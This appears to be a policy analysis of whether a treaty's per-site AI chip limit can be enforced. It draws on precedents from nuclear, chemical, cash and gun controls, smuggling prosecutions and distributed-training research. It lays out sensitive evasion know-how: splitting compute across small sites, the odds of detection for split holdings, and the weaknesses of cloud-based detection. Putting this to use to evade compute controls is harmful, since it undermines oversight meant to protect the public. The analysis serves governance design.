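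Having few sellers helps enforcement only if new ones cannot quickly replace them. The DEA's closure of two large precursor suppliers in 1995 disrupted the methamphetamine market only temporarily. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) expect control of sales to last longer for AI chips because so few companies can make them. They divide enforcement into three tasks: preventing misuse at monitored sites, tracking new chips into those sites, and finding hidden chips. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as the threshold falls. Their analysis covers only technical feasibility, and they acknowledge that legal, commercial or sovereignty obstacles might cause trouble sooner.

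### Who counts, and across how many sellers

A French tax reform reduced the information that people below a certain level of wealth had to report. *Tax Design, Information, and Elasticities* (2024) finds that annual growth in these taxpayers' reported wealth was then 20 percent lower on average. Their labour and capital incomes, which other parties reported, did not respond in this way. The paper concludes that people were probably evading tax on assets that only they reported.

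The American chemical programme had the same weakness, since officials used distances that facilities calculated themselves, often wrongly. The Biological Weapons Convention, which has no formal inspections, is a more serious example. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes how the Soviet Union secretly developed biological weapons despite the treaty until defectors exposed the programme.

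An independent count is not enough to enforce a threshold if people can divide purchases among themselves. Methamphetamine lab incidents rose even in states that recorded cold medicine sales electronically. Comparing two independent counts helps only if they normally agree, and the OPCW's paired reports of chemical shipments usually do not.

Adding up a buyer's purchases across sellers makes it harder to stay under a threshold by dividing them. US regulators sort radioactive materials, which hospitals use to treat cancer and companies use to inspect welds, into five categories by quantity. Category 3 starts at the amount that can cause permanent injury, and category 2 starts at ten times that. A national database tracks every category 1 and 2 source, and licensees must report each transaction by the end of the next business day. The database does not include category 3 sources, so a buyer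 could accumulate a category 2 quantity from several sellers without the purchases appearing there.

For GAO's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2022), investigators set up shell companies, forged a licence and bought a category 3 quantity from each of two vendors. They refused both deliveries, but GAO concluded that a criminal might use the same method to assemble a category 2 quantity. The forgery mattered at least as much as the failure to add up purchases across vendors, since the first vendor could have stopped its sale by checking the licence with the regulator. In 2024 GAO reported that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had still not acted on 11 of its 18 recommendations, including central tracking of category 3 sources.

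Splitting a training run across cloud providers presents a similar problem. According to *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), one provider can detect a run spread over its own data centres relatively easily. A run spread over several providers is harder to detect because they would have to share customer information, which raises commercial and competition-law concerns. A shared log let cold medicine sellers detect purchases spread across sellers, but it did not show when several names belonged to one ring.

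### Punishing the split

A penalty for deliberate splitting can cover cases that aggregation misses. Under the cash rules, for example, the offence applies even when someone divides the money among banks that do not share records.

It is hard to tell how many people the cash penalty deters, and very few suspected cases end in a conviction. The offence also depends on purpose, which investigators have to infer from patterns that honest businesses can produce too. The IRS seizures from shopkeepers showed that the penalty gave investigators strong powers but no reliable way to choose whom to use them on.

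Scher and colleagues propose a similar ban for chips, under which governments may not break up a cluster so that it no longer meets the definition. If purchase records show that 64 chips were once in the same room, inspectors have good evidence that someone divided them. They would have much less evidence against an owner who bought the same chips in four lots and never put them together.

### Recombination and substitutes

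If separated parts have to be brought back together, police or inspectors get a second chance to notice them. A state that removes uranium from several plants can't use it in a weapon until it has combined enough of it. The 2015 agreement required Iran to remove the pipes that its surplus centrifuges needed to enrich uranium efficiently.

The evidence from consumer goods is weaker. Smurfing rings did have to gather their boxes of medicine, but new small-batch methods reduced the number each lab needed. Cash and handguns are useful in small amounts. A trafficker may still gather 25 guns for the drive north, but each gun works on its own. For AI, *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) warns that the parts of a divided training run increasingly need to exchange data only occasionally, which makes the connection between them harder to detect.

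The lack of an easy substitute may matter most. A government that wants a nuclear weapon has hardly any alternative to plutonium and highly enriched uranium. Methamphetamine makers had several other precursors, so limits on cold medicine closed labs without much reducing use of the drug. Gun traffickers could get round one state's purchase limits by buying in another. The killing of Navalny shows that even the Chemical Weapons Convention, which covers almost every country, can't list every poison in advance.

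Substitution can also make a failing rule look successful. Officials usually measure use of the controlled good, which falls whether people give up or switch to something else. For example, the fall in Virginia's share of traced guns could have happened even if the total did not fall. The equivalent mistake for a chip limit would be to count the chips in declared facilities and treat a high number as proof that nobody was training elsewhere.

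### Changing the number

Governments can revise most of these thresholds but seldom do. The Treasury has been able to raise the $10,000 cash reporting threshold since 1972 but has not, and the IAEA has kept its 8 kg threshold for plutonium despite decades of criticism. The chemical weapons lists are a better example of updating, because member states added several groups of nerve agents in 2019.

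The rule for revising a threshold can also give one government a veto. The Wassenaar Arrangement, through which states coordinate their export controls on arms and dual-use goods, makes decisions by consensus. As Wasil and colleagues note, other members have accused Russia of blocking updates to the control lists. Under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, the head of its technical body could change the chip limit immediately if waiting would create a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it, so either government could end an emergency reduction.

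Baker finds that the strongest nuclear inspection systems all developed from weaker ones. Governments strengthened safeguards after Iraq came close to building a nuclear weapon despite inspections. Starting with weak inspections and strengthening them later is realistic, but it is risky for the chip limit, whose supporters believe a single successful evasion could be catastrophic.

### Staying just below the line

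Some people avoid a rule by staying slightly below its threshold, without splitting anything. Economists call the resulting excess of cases "bunching" and use it to estimate how costly the rule is. *Regulatory Costs of Being Public* (2021) explains that no bunching appears if a rule costs nothing to follow, because nobody has a reason to avoid it. Harju, Matikka and Rauhanen (2016) found many small firms in Finland with sales just below the level at which they would have to charge value-added tax.

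However, companies do not always bunch below a threshold. *Estimating Firms' Responses to Securities Regulation Using a Bunching Approach* examines American companies near a regulatory threshold of $75 million in shares held by outside investors. It finds no detectable bunching before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 tightened the rules for listed companies, a modest amount from 2003 to 2009, and almost none from 2010 to 2015. The paper warns that a small amount of bunching does not prove the rule was cheap, because keeping shares below the threshold also costs a company something.

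An ordinary customer who buys two eight-chip servers will own exactly 16 H100-equivalents, so inspectors who looked for holdings clustered at or just below that number could not tell this customer from someone who had stopped there on purpose.

Banks have an advantage over a treaty body because they can try to keep secret the internal thresholds that trigger alerts on customers' transactions. According to *Searching for Smurfs* (2023), smaller transactions are less likely to trigger an alert, but each one adds to the launderer's costs. A launderer who does not know the threshold may split the money more than necessary or not enough. An international agreement has to publish its limit, so an evader would know exactly how many chips each site could hold without exceeding it.

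### The arithmetic of splitting

An evader who wants a total quantity Q under a limit q needs about N = Q/q holders, rounded up. If the authorities detect each holder independently with probability p, the chance that they catch at least one is:

chance of at least one detection = 1 − (1 − p)^N

The term (1 − p)^N is the chance that every holder escapes. The table uses a detection probability of 2 percent, chosen only for illustration:

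| Goal | Number of parts | Chance of at least one detection | Average number detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 in cash, in deposits below $10,000 | 11 | 20% | 0.2 |
| 25 handguns in a month, one per buyer | 25 | 40% | 0.5 |
| 1,000 H100s, at most 16 per site | 63 | 72% | 1.3 |

On these assumptions, a low limit makes a large project risky, but an evader who trains for longer needs fewer sites. In nine months, about 43 H100s could reach the amount of training compute that the draft bans. They would fit into three sites, and the chance of detecting at least one is only 6 percent.

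Lowering the limit also helps less than the formula suggests, because smaller sites are harder to find. Cutting it from 16 chips to 8 would raise the number of sites needed for 1,000 chips (N) from 63 to 125. If the chance of finding each site (p) fell from 2 percent to 1 percent, the chance of finding at least one would still be 72 percent. When p is small, this chance depends mainly on N × p, so a lower limit helps only if p falls by a smaller factor than N rises.

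Nobody has measured p for chip sites of this size. Koopmanschap and Barten find that even 100 H100-equivalents fit in a 12-metre container with no distinctive cooling equipment, so satellites would contribute almost nothing. Most of the 2 percent would have to come from sales records, informants and other intelligence.

The formula also assumes that each site is found or missed independently, which is unrealistic because investigators may miss many sites for the same reason. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that investigators have a good source, which gives them a 20 percent chance of finding each site, and that without one they find nothing. The chance of finding any given site is still 2 percent, but the chance of finding at least one of 63 falls from 72 percent to about 10 percent, because adding sites does not help investigators who have no source.

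Connections between the parts of a split transaction can raise the risk of detection. If one person makes all 11 deposits at the same bank, staff may notice the pattern even though no single deposit looks odd. Deposits by 11 people at 11 banks would be much harder to connect.

Each part may also be lawful by itself. An inspector who finds 16 chips in an office has found a permitted cluster and must still show that it is part of a larger one. The probability p should therefore be the chance of discovering that connection, which may be far lower than the chance of finding the chips.

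The effect of detecting one part depends on how much that part reveals about the others. On average, the authorities detect the fraction p of the parts, however many there are. If finding one site doesn't lead them to others, an evader with 63 sites loses about one and can replace it. The Tennessee cold medicine ring carried on buying after the log blocked one of its purchases. A handgun's serial number can lead police to the person who bought it, but a straw buyer may know only the recruiter. One detection stops the whole project only if records or people lead from that part to the rest, and an organiser who expects this has a reason to keep the parts separate.

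## How do AI chips compare with uranium, chemicals, cash and guns as things to count?

AI chips are easier to count than most dual-use goods when they leave the factory, but harder to track afterwards. Each is a separate object that costs tens of thousands of dollars, and its maker can give it a serial number. But owners can resell chips, keep a few servers in an ordinary building or rent them to strangers. A given number of chips also becomes more useful every year.

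| Good | Can inspectors count separate items? | Can someone use it without holding it? | Does a fixed amount keep its meaning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | Yes in fuel assemblies, no as powder or solution | No | Nearly, because weapon designs change slowly |
| Chemical precursors | No, inspectors have to weigh or measure them | No | Yes, for a given chemical |
| Cash | Yes, but banks report only the value | No | No, inflation makes the limit stricter |
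| Handguns | Yes | Only by borrowing one | Yes |
| AI chips | Yes | Yes, by renting them over a network | No, because chips and training methods improve |

### Counting at the factory

Very few companies can make AI chips. According to the draft treaty notes on MIRI's website If Anyone Builds It, NVIDIA designs the vast majority of them, and Taiwan's TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors. Two or three companies dominate the special memory that AI chips need. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the finest circuits.

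AI chips have a narrower supply chain than nuclear goods. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, counts between 6 and 59 manufacturers for each dual-use item on the list of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, through which states coordinate nuclear exports. Many steps in making AI chips have only one to three manufacturers. Inspectors could therefore start counting when a plant makes the memory and processors, then follow them through packaging, testing and server assembly. In Iran, by contrast, the IAEA's count of centrifuge rotors began with an inventory that Iran supplied.

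A factory count covers only new chips. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, expects tracking these to be considerably easier than finding chips already sold. Buyers had acquired roughly 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, but that total is uncertain. In April 2026 Epoch AI found that its database of chip owners had overstated the total by about a million H100-equivalents, or 5 percent, because it had not properly subtracted the cloud company Oracle's chips from a residual category. A government with access to sales records should do better, but an error of that size would be enough for 62,500 clusters of 16 H100-equivalents.

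Unrecorded chips matter less as they age, because they are typically useful for only a few years. An unrecorded kilogram of plutonium remains dangerous for thousands of years, and a handgun can work for decades.

### How big a cluster must be before outsiders notice

Large data centres are hard to hide because of their size and electricity use. The notes on If Anyone Builds It estimate how easily authorities could find clusters of different sizes. The power figures below are rough and assume 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the power used by the server and cooling.

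| H100-equivalents | Approximate power | Estimated difficulty of finding the cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 140 megawatts | Easy |
| 10,000 | 14 megawatts | Probably fairly easy |
| 1,000 | 1.4 megawatts | Unclear |
| Below 100 | Under 140 kilowatts | May be quite difficult |

Sixteen chips would use about 22 kilowatts, as much as ten electric kettles. According to the notes, such a cluster is unlikely to be found from above. Authorities would instead check distributors' sales records, interview technicians who build data centres and require owners to report their chips.

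The estimates are the authors' judgement, and independent evidence supports them best for the largest and smallest sites. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates power monitoring as ready for coarse detection of large sites and notes that infrared imaging can reveal undeclared data centres by their heat. But power use alone cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, and Ansari found no published study of how often such monitoring raises false alarms. Koopmanschap and Barten found that 100 H100-equivalents fit in a container without distinctive cooling, which supports MIRI's pessimism about the smallest sites.

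Software can identify training more precisely if a cloud provider shares data about its machines. Ansari reports classifiers that were 95 percent accurate, but nobody has systematically tested them against people who disguise their work. Even without disguise, most of the sites flagged could be false alarms if few sites were training models. Suppose inspectors could apply such a test to 10,000 small sites, ten of which were secretly training a model. If the test were wrong 5 percent of the time for both kinds of site, it would flag nine or ten of the sites that were training a model and about 500 that were not.

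### How many chips have already gone missing

Smuggling to China offers a partial test of how well sellers and governments can track chips after a sale. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, predicted that smugglers could move thousands to tens of thousands of chips a year (CNAS 2023). Its median estimate for 2024 was 140,000 (CNAS 2025).

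The most detailed recent estimate is Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which also compares its result with one by an analyst at ChinaTalk, a publication on Chinese technology:

| Estimate | Period | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| ChinaTalk | Through 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

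Epoch AI used two methods to estimate how many AI chips had been smuggled into China. The first added up the chips in indictments and press investigations, about 282,000 H100-equivalents, then adjusted the total down for false or exaggerated allegations and up for undetected smuggling. This gave a median of 530,000. The second multiplied the number of sellers in China's grey market by the volume each one handled, which gave a median of 700,000. A weighted combination of the two gave 660,000.

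The estimated number of smuggled chips depends heavily on the share of smuggling that is detected. Epoch AI put that share at 10 to 80 percent, with a median of 25 percent, based partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud. The same known cases imply a total eight times larger at 10 percent than at 80 percent. Two cases, neither fully proved, account for nearly nine-tenths of the chips in Epoch AI's list. Agreement among the three estimates adds only limited support, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI's market method follows the CNAS model.

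Trade records provide a separate check, similar to the OPCW's comparison of exporters' and importers' reports. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. The gap could reflect large-scale smuggling, but it could also arise because countries record goods in transit differently.

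Epoch AI's median estimate is 660,000 H100-equivalents, about 3 percent of the world's AI computing capacity. A factory count could therefore give the right number of chips but the wrong location for 3 percent of them. Losing track of only 3 percent would be an excellent result for controls on cold medicine, but 660,000 H100-equivalents would fill more than 41,000 clusters of 16, and a patient evader might need only three of those clusters.

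The smuggling rate is only a rough guide to what would happen under a treaty. Many of the smuggled chips probably went to Chinese companies, which would have to declare them if China joined. Selling them is legal inside China, so Chinese authorities could easily find many of the traders. But the estimates leave out chips that people lawfully bought elsewhere and might hide once a limit took effect.

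### What the prosecutions show

In one of Epoch AI's two largest cases, the evidence is a gap in an inventory. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 NVIDIA chips by November 2025, but NVIDIA could locate only about 86,000 of them at the company's sites. The missing 50,000 are the equivalent of "material unaccounted for" at a plutonium plant, except that chips are separate objects, so the gap can't be explained by powder stuck in the pipes. No one has proven that the missing chips went to China. Head Topics' *US Adds AI Chip License Rules for Five Nations, Blacklists Megaspeed* reports that the United States put Megaspeed on a trade blacklist in November 2026.

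The court cases describe straw purchases by companies. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) describes a Florida firm, Janford Realtor, that allegedly bought chips for China but had never completed a property deal. In another case, prosecutors in Houston say a US warehouse replaced NVIDIA's labels with those of a brand that did not exist. In a third, the US Department of Justice alleges that three people named Thai companies as the buyers of servers meant for China.

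Greg Lui, a Californian charged in 2026, allegedly sent $300 million of servers to China through Malaysia and Singapore. Shipping them to those two countries did not then require a US licence. A count at the point of sale would have recorded the chips under the wrong owner. NDTV Profit's *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China* reports that one of his orders was for 27 servers with H100s. At the usual eight chips per server, that order held 216 chips, enough for 13 clusters of 16.

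The largest case shows that inspectors can count the wrong thing. Prosecutors accuse three people linked to the server maker Super Micro, including a co-founder, of conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion of servers to China. In August 2025 the company's compliance staff recorded 2,107 servers at a buyer's premises, but prosecutors say these were dummies and the real ones were already gone. Before a US government inspection that December, a recording allegedly captured the conspirators using a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers. The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* reports that the contractor Ting-Wei Sun admitted four counts. The co-founder, Yih-Shyan Liaw, has pleaded not guilty, and the third defendant is at large.

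Some transfers may not involve smuggling. *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) describes a CBS News investigation that found Chinese-owned companies in the United States had obtained advanced chips, and that some then leased or sold them to firms in Southeast Asia. As with handguns, a record that ends at the first sale gives little information about later owners.

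### Using chips without owning them

Building a plutonium bomb requires obtaining the plutonium, but a developer can train a model on rented chips in another country and download the weights. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that about 9 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 to 2025 are available for rent.

An intact seal on a plutonium store shows that nobody has used the plutonium, but a chip can stay in its declared building and still train a prohibited model for a customer on another continent. The draft agreement allows rental, and depends on it for owners who must move their chips into larger facilities, but its inspectors would have to check what the chips were doing as well as how many there were.

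US export rules long controlled the shipment of chips more tightly than their use. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department extended the rules to rented computing. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that gives a company based in China or certain other countries access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) converts this to about 750 H100s.

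Like the cash rules, the rule applies to the person behind the transaction. It covers customers whose ultimate parent company is in a restricted country and intermediaries acting for such companies. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the rule adds together data centres that share resources or workloads. If a data centre refuses to provide information about its customers, the supplier is presumed to know of a prohibited use.

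The figure is far too high for enforcing the draft agreement, though it was never meant for that. On the MIRI team's assumptions, 750 H100s would reach 10^24 FLOP in about 15 days.

### Why the number does not stay put

The IAEA has used a threshold of 8 kg for plutonium since the 1970s, and critics who want a lower figure mostly dispute its assumptions about weapon design. A threshold based on the number of chips goes out of date much faster, because the average chip keeps getting more powerful. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that Broadcom shipped 65 percent more of its AI chips in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, while their total computing capacity doubled. It estimates that the 800,000 chips shipped in the third quarter were equivalent to 2 million H100s.

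Counting in H100-equivalents corrects for faster chips, but only for the type of work the unit measures. Epoch AI defines the unit by speed on 8-bit numbers. By that measure, world capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, while the capacity to run AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, grew 4.6-fold. Running a model also depends on memory and on how quickly chips exchange data.

Changing the unit of hardware being counted cannot correct for better training methods. Barnett cites estimates that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. At the low end, a limit of 16 chips would have to fall to about 5 after a year to keep the same protection. At the high end, 16 chips could do as much after a year as 960 could at the start, so the limit would have to fall below one chip within that year. This range is so wide that the rate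 of progress matters more to the limit than any improvement in counting.

Barnett notes that a leading model might need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Unlike a nuclear bomb, a trained model can also be copied. If someone stole or released a dangerous model, a rule designed to prevent its training would still allow anyone with 16 chips to run it, or perhaps several copies of it.

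### What location checks on the chips could add

Inspectors would be harder to fool with dummies and stickers if they could verify a chip's location. In the simplest method, a computer in a known place sends the chip a message that it must answer using a secret key stored inside it. Light travels 300 km in a millisecond, so if the answer arrives within 10 milliseconds of the message being sent, the chip cannot be more than 1,500 km from that computer. Using several computers in different places could narrow down the location. A dummy server has no key, so it could not answer.

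Such a check could show that a chip sold to Malaysia had probably left the region, but not whether a room held 16 chips or 32. It would therefore support the register of declared chips but would not measure unmonitored clusters. If a chip stopped responding, that would raise an alarm but would not show where the chip had gone.

By December 2026 chip-tracking technology seemed ready for limited use, although nobody had publicly shown that it could withstand a determined government. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that NVIDIA staff told Democratic congressman Bill Foster that they could track chips, but put nothing in writing. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, had called the proposed requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". The Standard's *Nvidia faces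 new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* reports that at the end of November NVIDIA said it would require certain cloud providers outside the United States to use its tracking technology.

A bill in Congress, the Chip Security Act, would require chipmakers to track advanced chips and tell the government if they suspect diversion. Eastland reported in early December that the last key committee chairman had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which had not yet passed (*US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*). Under the act as drafted, chipmakers could also comply through inspections or companies' own statements, so it might not lead to checks on the chip itself.

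Checks on what a chip computes are much further away. H100s already contain counters that record FLOP, but Ansari considers them weak protection because engineers designed them for debugging and owners can reach them through the chip's firmware. Ansari cites an estimate that a secure meter would take 18 months to 4 years to develop, and that it would take another 4 years before enough chips had one. Even if work had started when Ansari's paper appeared in April 2026, secure meters would not be in widespread use until sometime between late 2031 and 2034.

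## Does a limit per site work when chips can cooperate over the internet?

A limit per site is weaker for AI chips than for plutonium, pills or cash, because chips at different sites can train one model without being moved. A government that hid plutonium at several sites would have to bring it together to make a weapon. Smurfs have to hand over their boxes of cold medicine, and Waldemar Ratzlaf, who bought cheques from several banks, needed them all at one casino. Inspectors or police might notice any of these movements.

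Sites that train a model together exchange only data, and the finished model is a file that anyone with access can copy. The draft agreement counts networked chips together, but inspectors still have to discover the connection. Splitting an AI workload among sites or cloud providers to keep each part below a regulatory threshold is called compute structuring, after the offence of splitting cash deposits.

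### Why training used to need one building

In the standard training method, many groups of chips each hold a copy of the model and process different batches of data. Each group calculates how the parameters should change to improve the model's answers on its batch. The groups then average their changes, which keeps the copies identical, and move on to the next batch. There is one change for every parameter, so each exchange is about as large as the model. The chips update one another several times a second, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*.

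Ordinary internet connections are far too slow for this. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) works through the example of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, over a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits a second. Counting data both sent and received:

time per exchange = 2 × 671 billion parameters × 32 bits ÷ 60 million bits per second ≈ 8 days

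Training the model took about 235,000 updates, so the exchanges alone would last some 5,000 years.

In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind published a method called DiLoCo, which makes the exchanges much less frequent. Each site trains its own copy for many steps, and then the sites share only the total change since the last exchange:

shared change = average over all sites of (parameters at last exchange − parameters now)

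The copies of the model drift apart between exchanges, so the result differs from that of ordinary training. According to Epoch AI, the method reduced traffic by a factor of up to 500 with only a small loss of quality. In the DeepSeek-V3 example, sending the data would still take about ten years, so developers also compress what they send.

The loss of quality grows with the number of sites. Going from one site to eight has the same effect as cutting the training computation by a factor of 1.5. If each further eightfold increase had the same effect, a run over 10,000 sites would need about six times as many FLOP as a run in one place to reach the same quality.

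Early versions of DiLoCo still made every site wait for the slowest. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), from Google, instead lets each site report to a coordinating program at its own pace. In a simulation of 2.4 million chips that each failed about once a year, one tightly linked system did useful work 40 percent of the time, compared with 86 percent for 16 independent groups. The real experiments used only about a thousand chips. Google designed the method for reliability, but it would also make enforcement harder, because a run that survives the failure of one site could also survive a raid on one site.

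### How far behind the frontier

Large companies already train across several data centres, mainly because one place can rarely supply enough electricity. *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, by Kryś, Sharma and Egan, gives OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Google's Gemini 1.5 as examples. Tom's Hardware's *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* describes new networking equipment for linking buildings, campuses and regions. The draft would put the chips at such large sites in declared facilities anyway. The harder case for a limit per site is a group of small sites on ordinary internet connections.

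Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, describe the largest such model that outsiders can download and test. Participants joined openly over the internet, and a public blockchain coordinated their work. The paper compares the result with earlier internet-trained models and with Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta trained in a conventional cluster and released in 2023:

| Model | Where developers trained it | Parameters | Training text (tokens, or fragments of words) | MMLU, a test of general knowledge | HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning |
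|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Internet | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 32.7% | 70.3% |
| Consilience | Internet | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 24.2% | 63.7% |
| Covenant-72B | Internet | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 67.1% | 80.6% |
| LLaMA-2-70B | One cluster | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 65.6% | 84.3% |

MMLU questions have four options each, so Consilience's score is no better than guessing. Covenant-72B roughly matches LLaMA-2-70B, but the two models learned from different data, so the comparison is weak evidence about the training method. The best openly available internet-trained model of early 2026 was therefore about as good as a model released nearly three years earlier.

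Another developer disputes Covenant's claim to the record. *DiLoCoX* (2025) reports training a model with 107 billion parameters over a 1-gigabit-per-second network. In March 2026 0G Labs (2026), which developed the model, complained that the press had overlooked it. The company said it had begun retraining the model publicly and would release the weights when it finished. In July Fair Observer's *You Don’t Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (2026) still gave 72 billion parameters as the record.

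At the usual six operations per parameter for each token, training Covenant-72B took 6 × 72 billion × 1.1 trillion ≈ 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP. The largest runs of 2025 took about a thousand times as much. Epoch AI estimates that computation in frontier runs has been growing about fivefold a year, so the gap would be several thousandfold by late 2026 if no larger internet run has taken place. Computation in internet training runs has grown faster, at about twentyfold a year, and would catch up in five and a half years if both trends held. Epoch AI doubts that developers training over the internet can gather enough chips to catch up this decade.

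This lag is reassuring for laws that start at 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP, but much less so for the draft agreement, whose ban starts at 10^24 FLOP. Training Covenant-72B already took about half that much. Barnett and other researchers judge that someone could combine clusters below the draft's limit to exceed its training ceilings, at extra cost. The public runs don't show whether anyone could do this secretly, because their participants had no reason to hide.

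### A limit on memory

The draft's limit on memory could hinder distributed training because, in the usual method, every site holds a complete copy of the model plus working data that takes up more space than the model. An owner can make up for slow chips by running them longer, but a site's memory limits the size of the model it can help train, however long it runs.

Memory is also worth counting because it is expensive. Kryś and colleagues note that the fastest kind often accounts for nearly half the cost of the most advanced chips. They suggest that export controls could focus more on this memory and on the equipment that connects chips within a server.

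The protection from a memory limit may weaken over time, because some newer methods divide the model itself among the sites, so no site needs enough memory for all of it. Pluralis Research has trained a model this way, but it had only 8 billion parameters, about a ninth as many as Covenant-72B. Barnett suggests that if a memory limit proved insufficient, governments could lower the permitted cluster size, though this would make tracking harder and more intrusive. A memory limit may also restrict owners whose chips have plenty of memory but are too slow for much training.

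### Registers, tip-offs and inspections

Distributed training spreads chips across sites but does not reduce the FLOP a model needs. Kryś and colleagues conclude that the amount of computing power still matters, and so do controls such as export restrictions. A register of chips would therefore help in a way that a limit per site cannot. If inspectors knew how many chips were missing from declared facilities, they would know the most chips a hidden run could use, whether at one site or a hundred.

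But the register would have to be extremely accurate to give the two-year delay the draft wants. On the draft's assumptions, 1,000 unaccounted H100s working together with no loss of efficiency could reach its ceiling on training compute in about 12 days. For a two-year delay, the evader could have no more than 16 in total. No government could achieve that while leaving every lawful cluster of 16 or fewer off the register. A good register could rule out a very large secret run, but not one just above the ceiling.

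Some chips would also be unaccounted for from the start. Barnett points out that smuggled chips may leave no sales or financial records. Governments that expect a ban might stockpile chips, and some may bar inspectors from military data centres.

Tip-offs could fill part of this gap. A run divided among many sites needs more premises, suppliers and technicians than a run in one place, so more people could report it. Barnett suggests that intelligence agencies could search for such operations and that internet providers could look for suspicious data transfers, though he adds that a competent adversary might defeat the providers' checks.

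An inspector who follows a tip-off to the right building may find better evidence than police get from catching a smurf, whose few boxes of cold medicine reveal little about the rest of the ring. In the usual form of distributed training, each site holds a copy of the whole model, so inspectors could examine it and estimate how much training it had received. They would then have grounds to look for the other sites, and finding those would matter if the run could continue without the one they had closed.

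The draft would also restrict research into distributed training. This might slow further progress, but developers have already published methods and released models. Barnett classifies the spread of distributed training as difficult to reverse.

### Can cloud providers spot a divided run?

Many developers rent their chips, and the companies that rent them out already keep detailed records. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, argue that these records would probably be enough to detect compute structuring. Their argument needs five assumptions:

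1. Fewer than ten cloud providers are able to host the training of a frontier model.
2. Providers can record the hardware, duration and network traffic of each job without reading the customer's code or data.
3. Providers verify who their customers are.
4. Providers report large jobs to one another or to a central body, using identifiers instead of names to protect privacy.
5. Developers want to finish training within about 18 months.

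A provider would first compare each job with three thresholds: total operations, operations per second, and the speed of the links between machines. A job above all three counts as training, and a job above only one or two counts as possible training. The threshold for total operations has to be well below the legal one, because each job may be part of a larger training run. Seferis and Fist suggest 10^24 FLOP for a law that starts at 10^26.

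The provider or central body would then add together a customer's suspect jobs. It would count jobs that ran one after another, and jobs that ran at the same time if they exchanged more than a set amount of data. If the combined total or speed were too high, the customer would face an inspection.

The speed test follows the same logic as the draft's limit of 16 chips. Seferis and Fist would set it so that anyone below it would need at least three years to train a frontier model, which by then would no longer be at the frontier. Performing 10^26 FLOP in three years requires about 10^18 operations a second. That takes roughly 1,000 H100s on the draft's assumptions that each chip performs 2 × 10^15 operations a second on 8-bit numbers and runs half the time.

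Seferis and Fist consider two ways a customer might escape notice. The first is to disguise the work, but they argue that a customer can only add misleading activity and cannot remove the calculations that training requires. The second is to exchange less data between sites. They argue that even a thousandfold reduction would leave a large amount of traffic at regular intervals, which would stand out because an ordinary training job doesn't need to send data elsewhere.

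They admit their approach would fail if the separate parts could train almost independently, because with so little data passing between them, the traffic would not show that the jobs were connected. The problem would be worse if each part could also be small. They say governments might then need checks built into the chips.

Seferis and Fist argue for this but do not test it on real workloads, and they note that the public datasets of cloud jobs do not represent frontier training. One of their supporting claims, that researchers had shown distributed training only for models of up to a billion parameters, is out of date because Covenant-72B appeared in the same month as their paper. Their point about traffic still applies to that model, because the sites training it had to keep exchanging updates.

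The scheme suits a high legal threshold better than a low one. The draft's monitoring threshold is 10^22 FLOP, so keeping the same hundredfold margin would mean flagging jobs of 10^20 FLOP. A single H100 can reach that in a little over a day, so a great many ordinary customers would be flagged. Far more than ten companies can host jobs of that size, so the assumption about the number of providers would fail too. Chips that people own and keep on their own premises would not appear in any provider's records. Ansari adds that software for recognising training becomes less accurate when a run is divided among providers.

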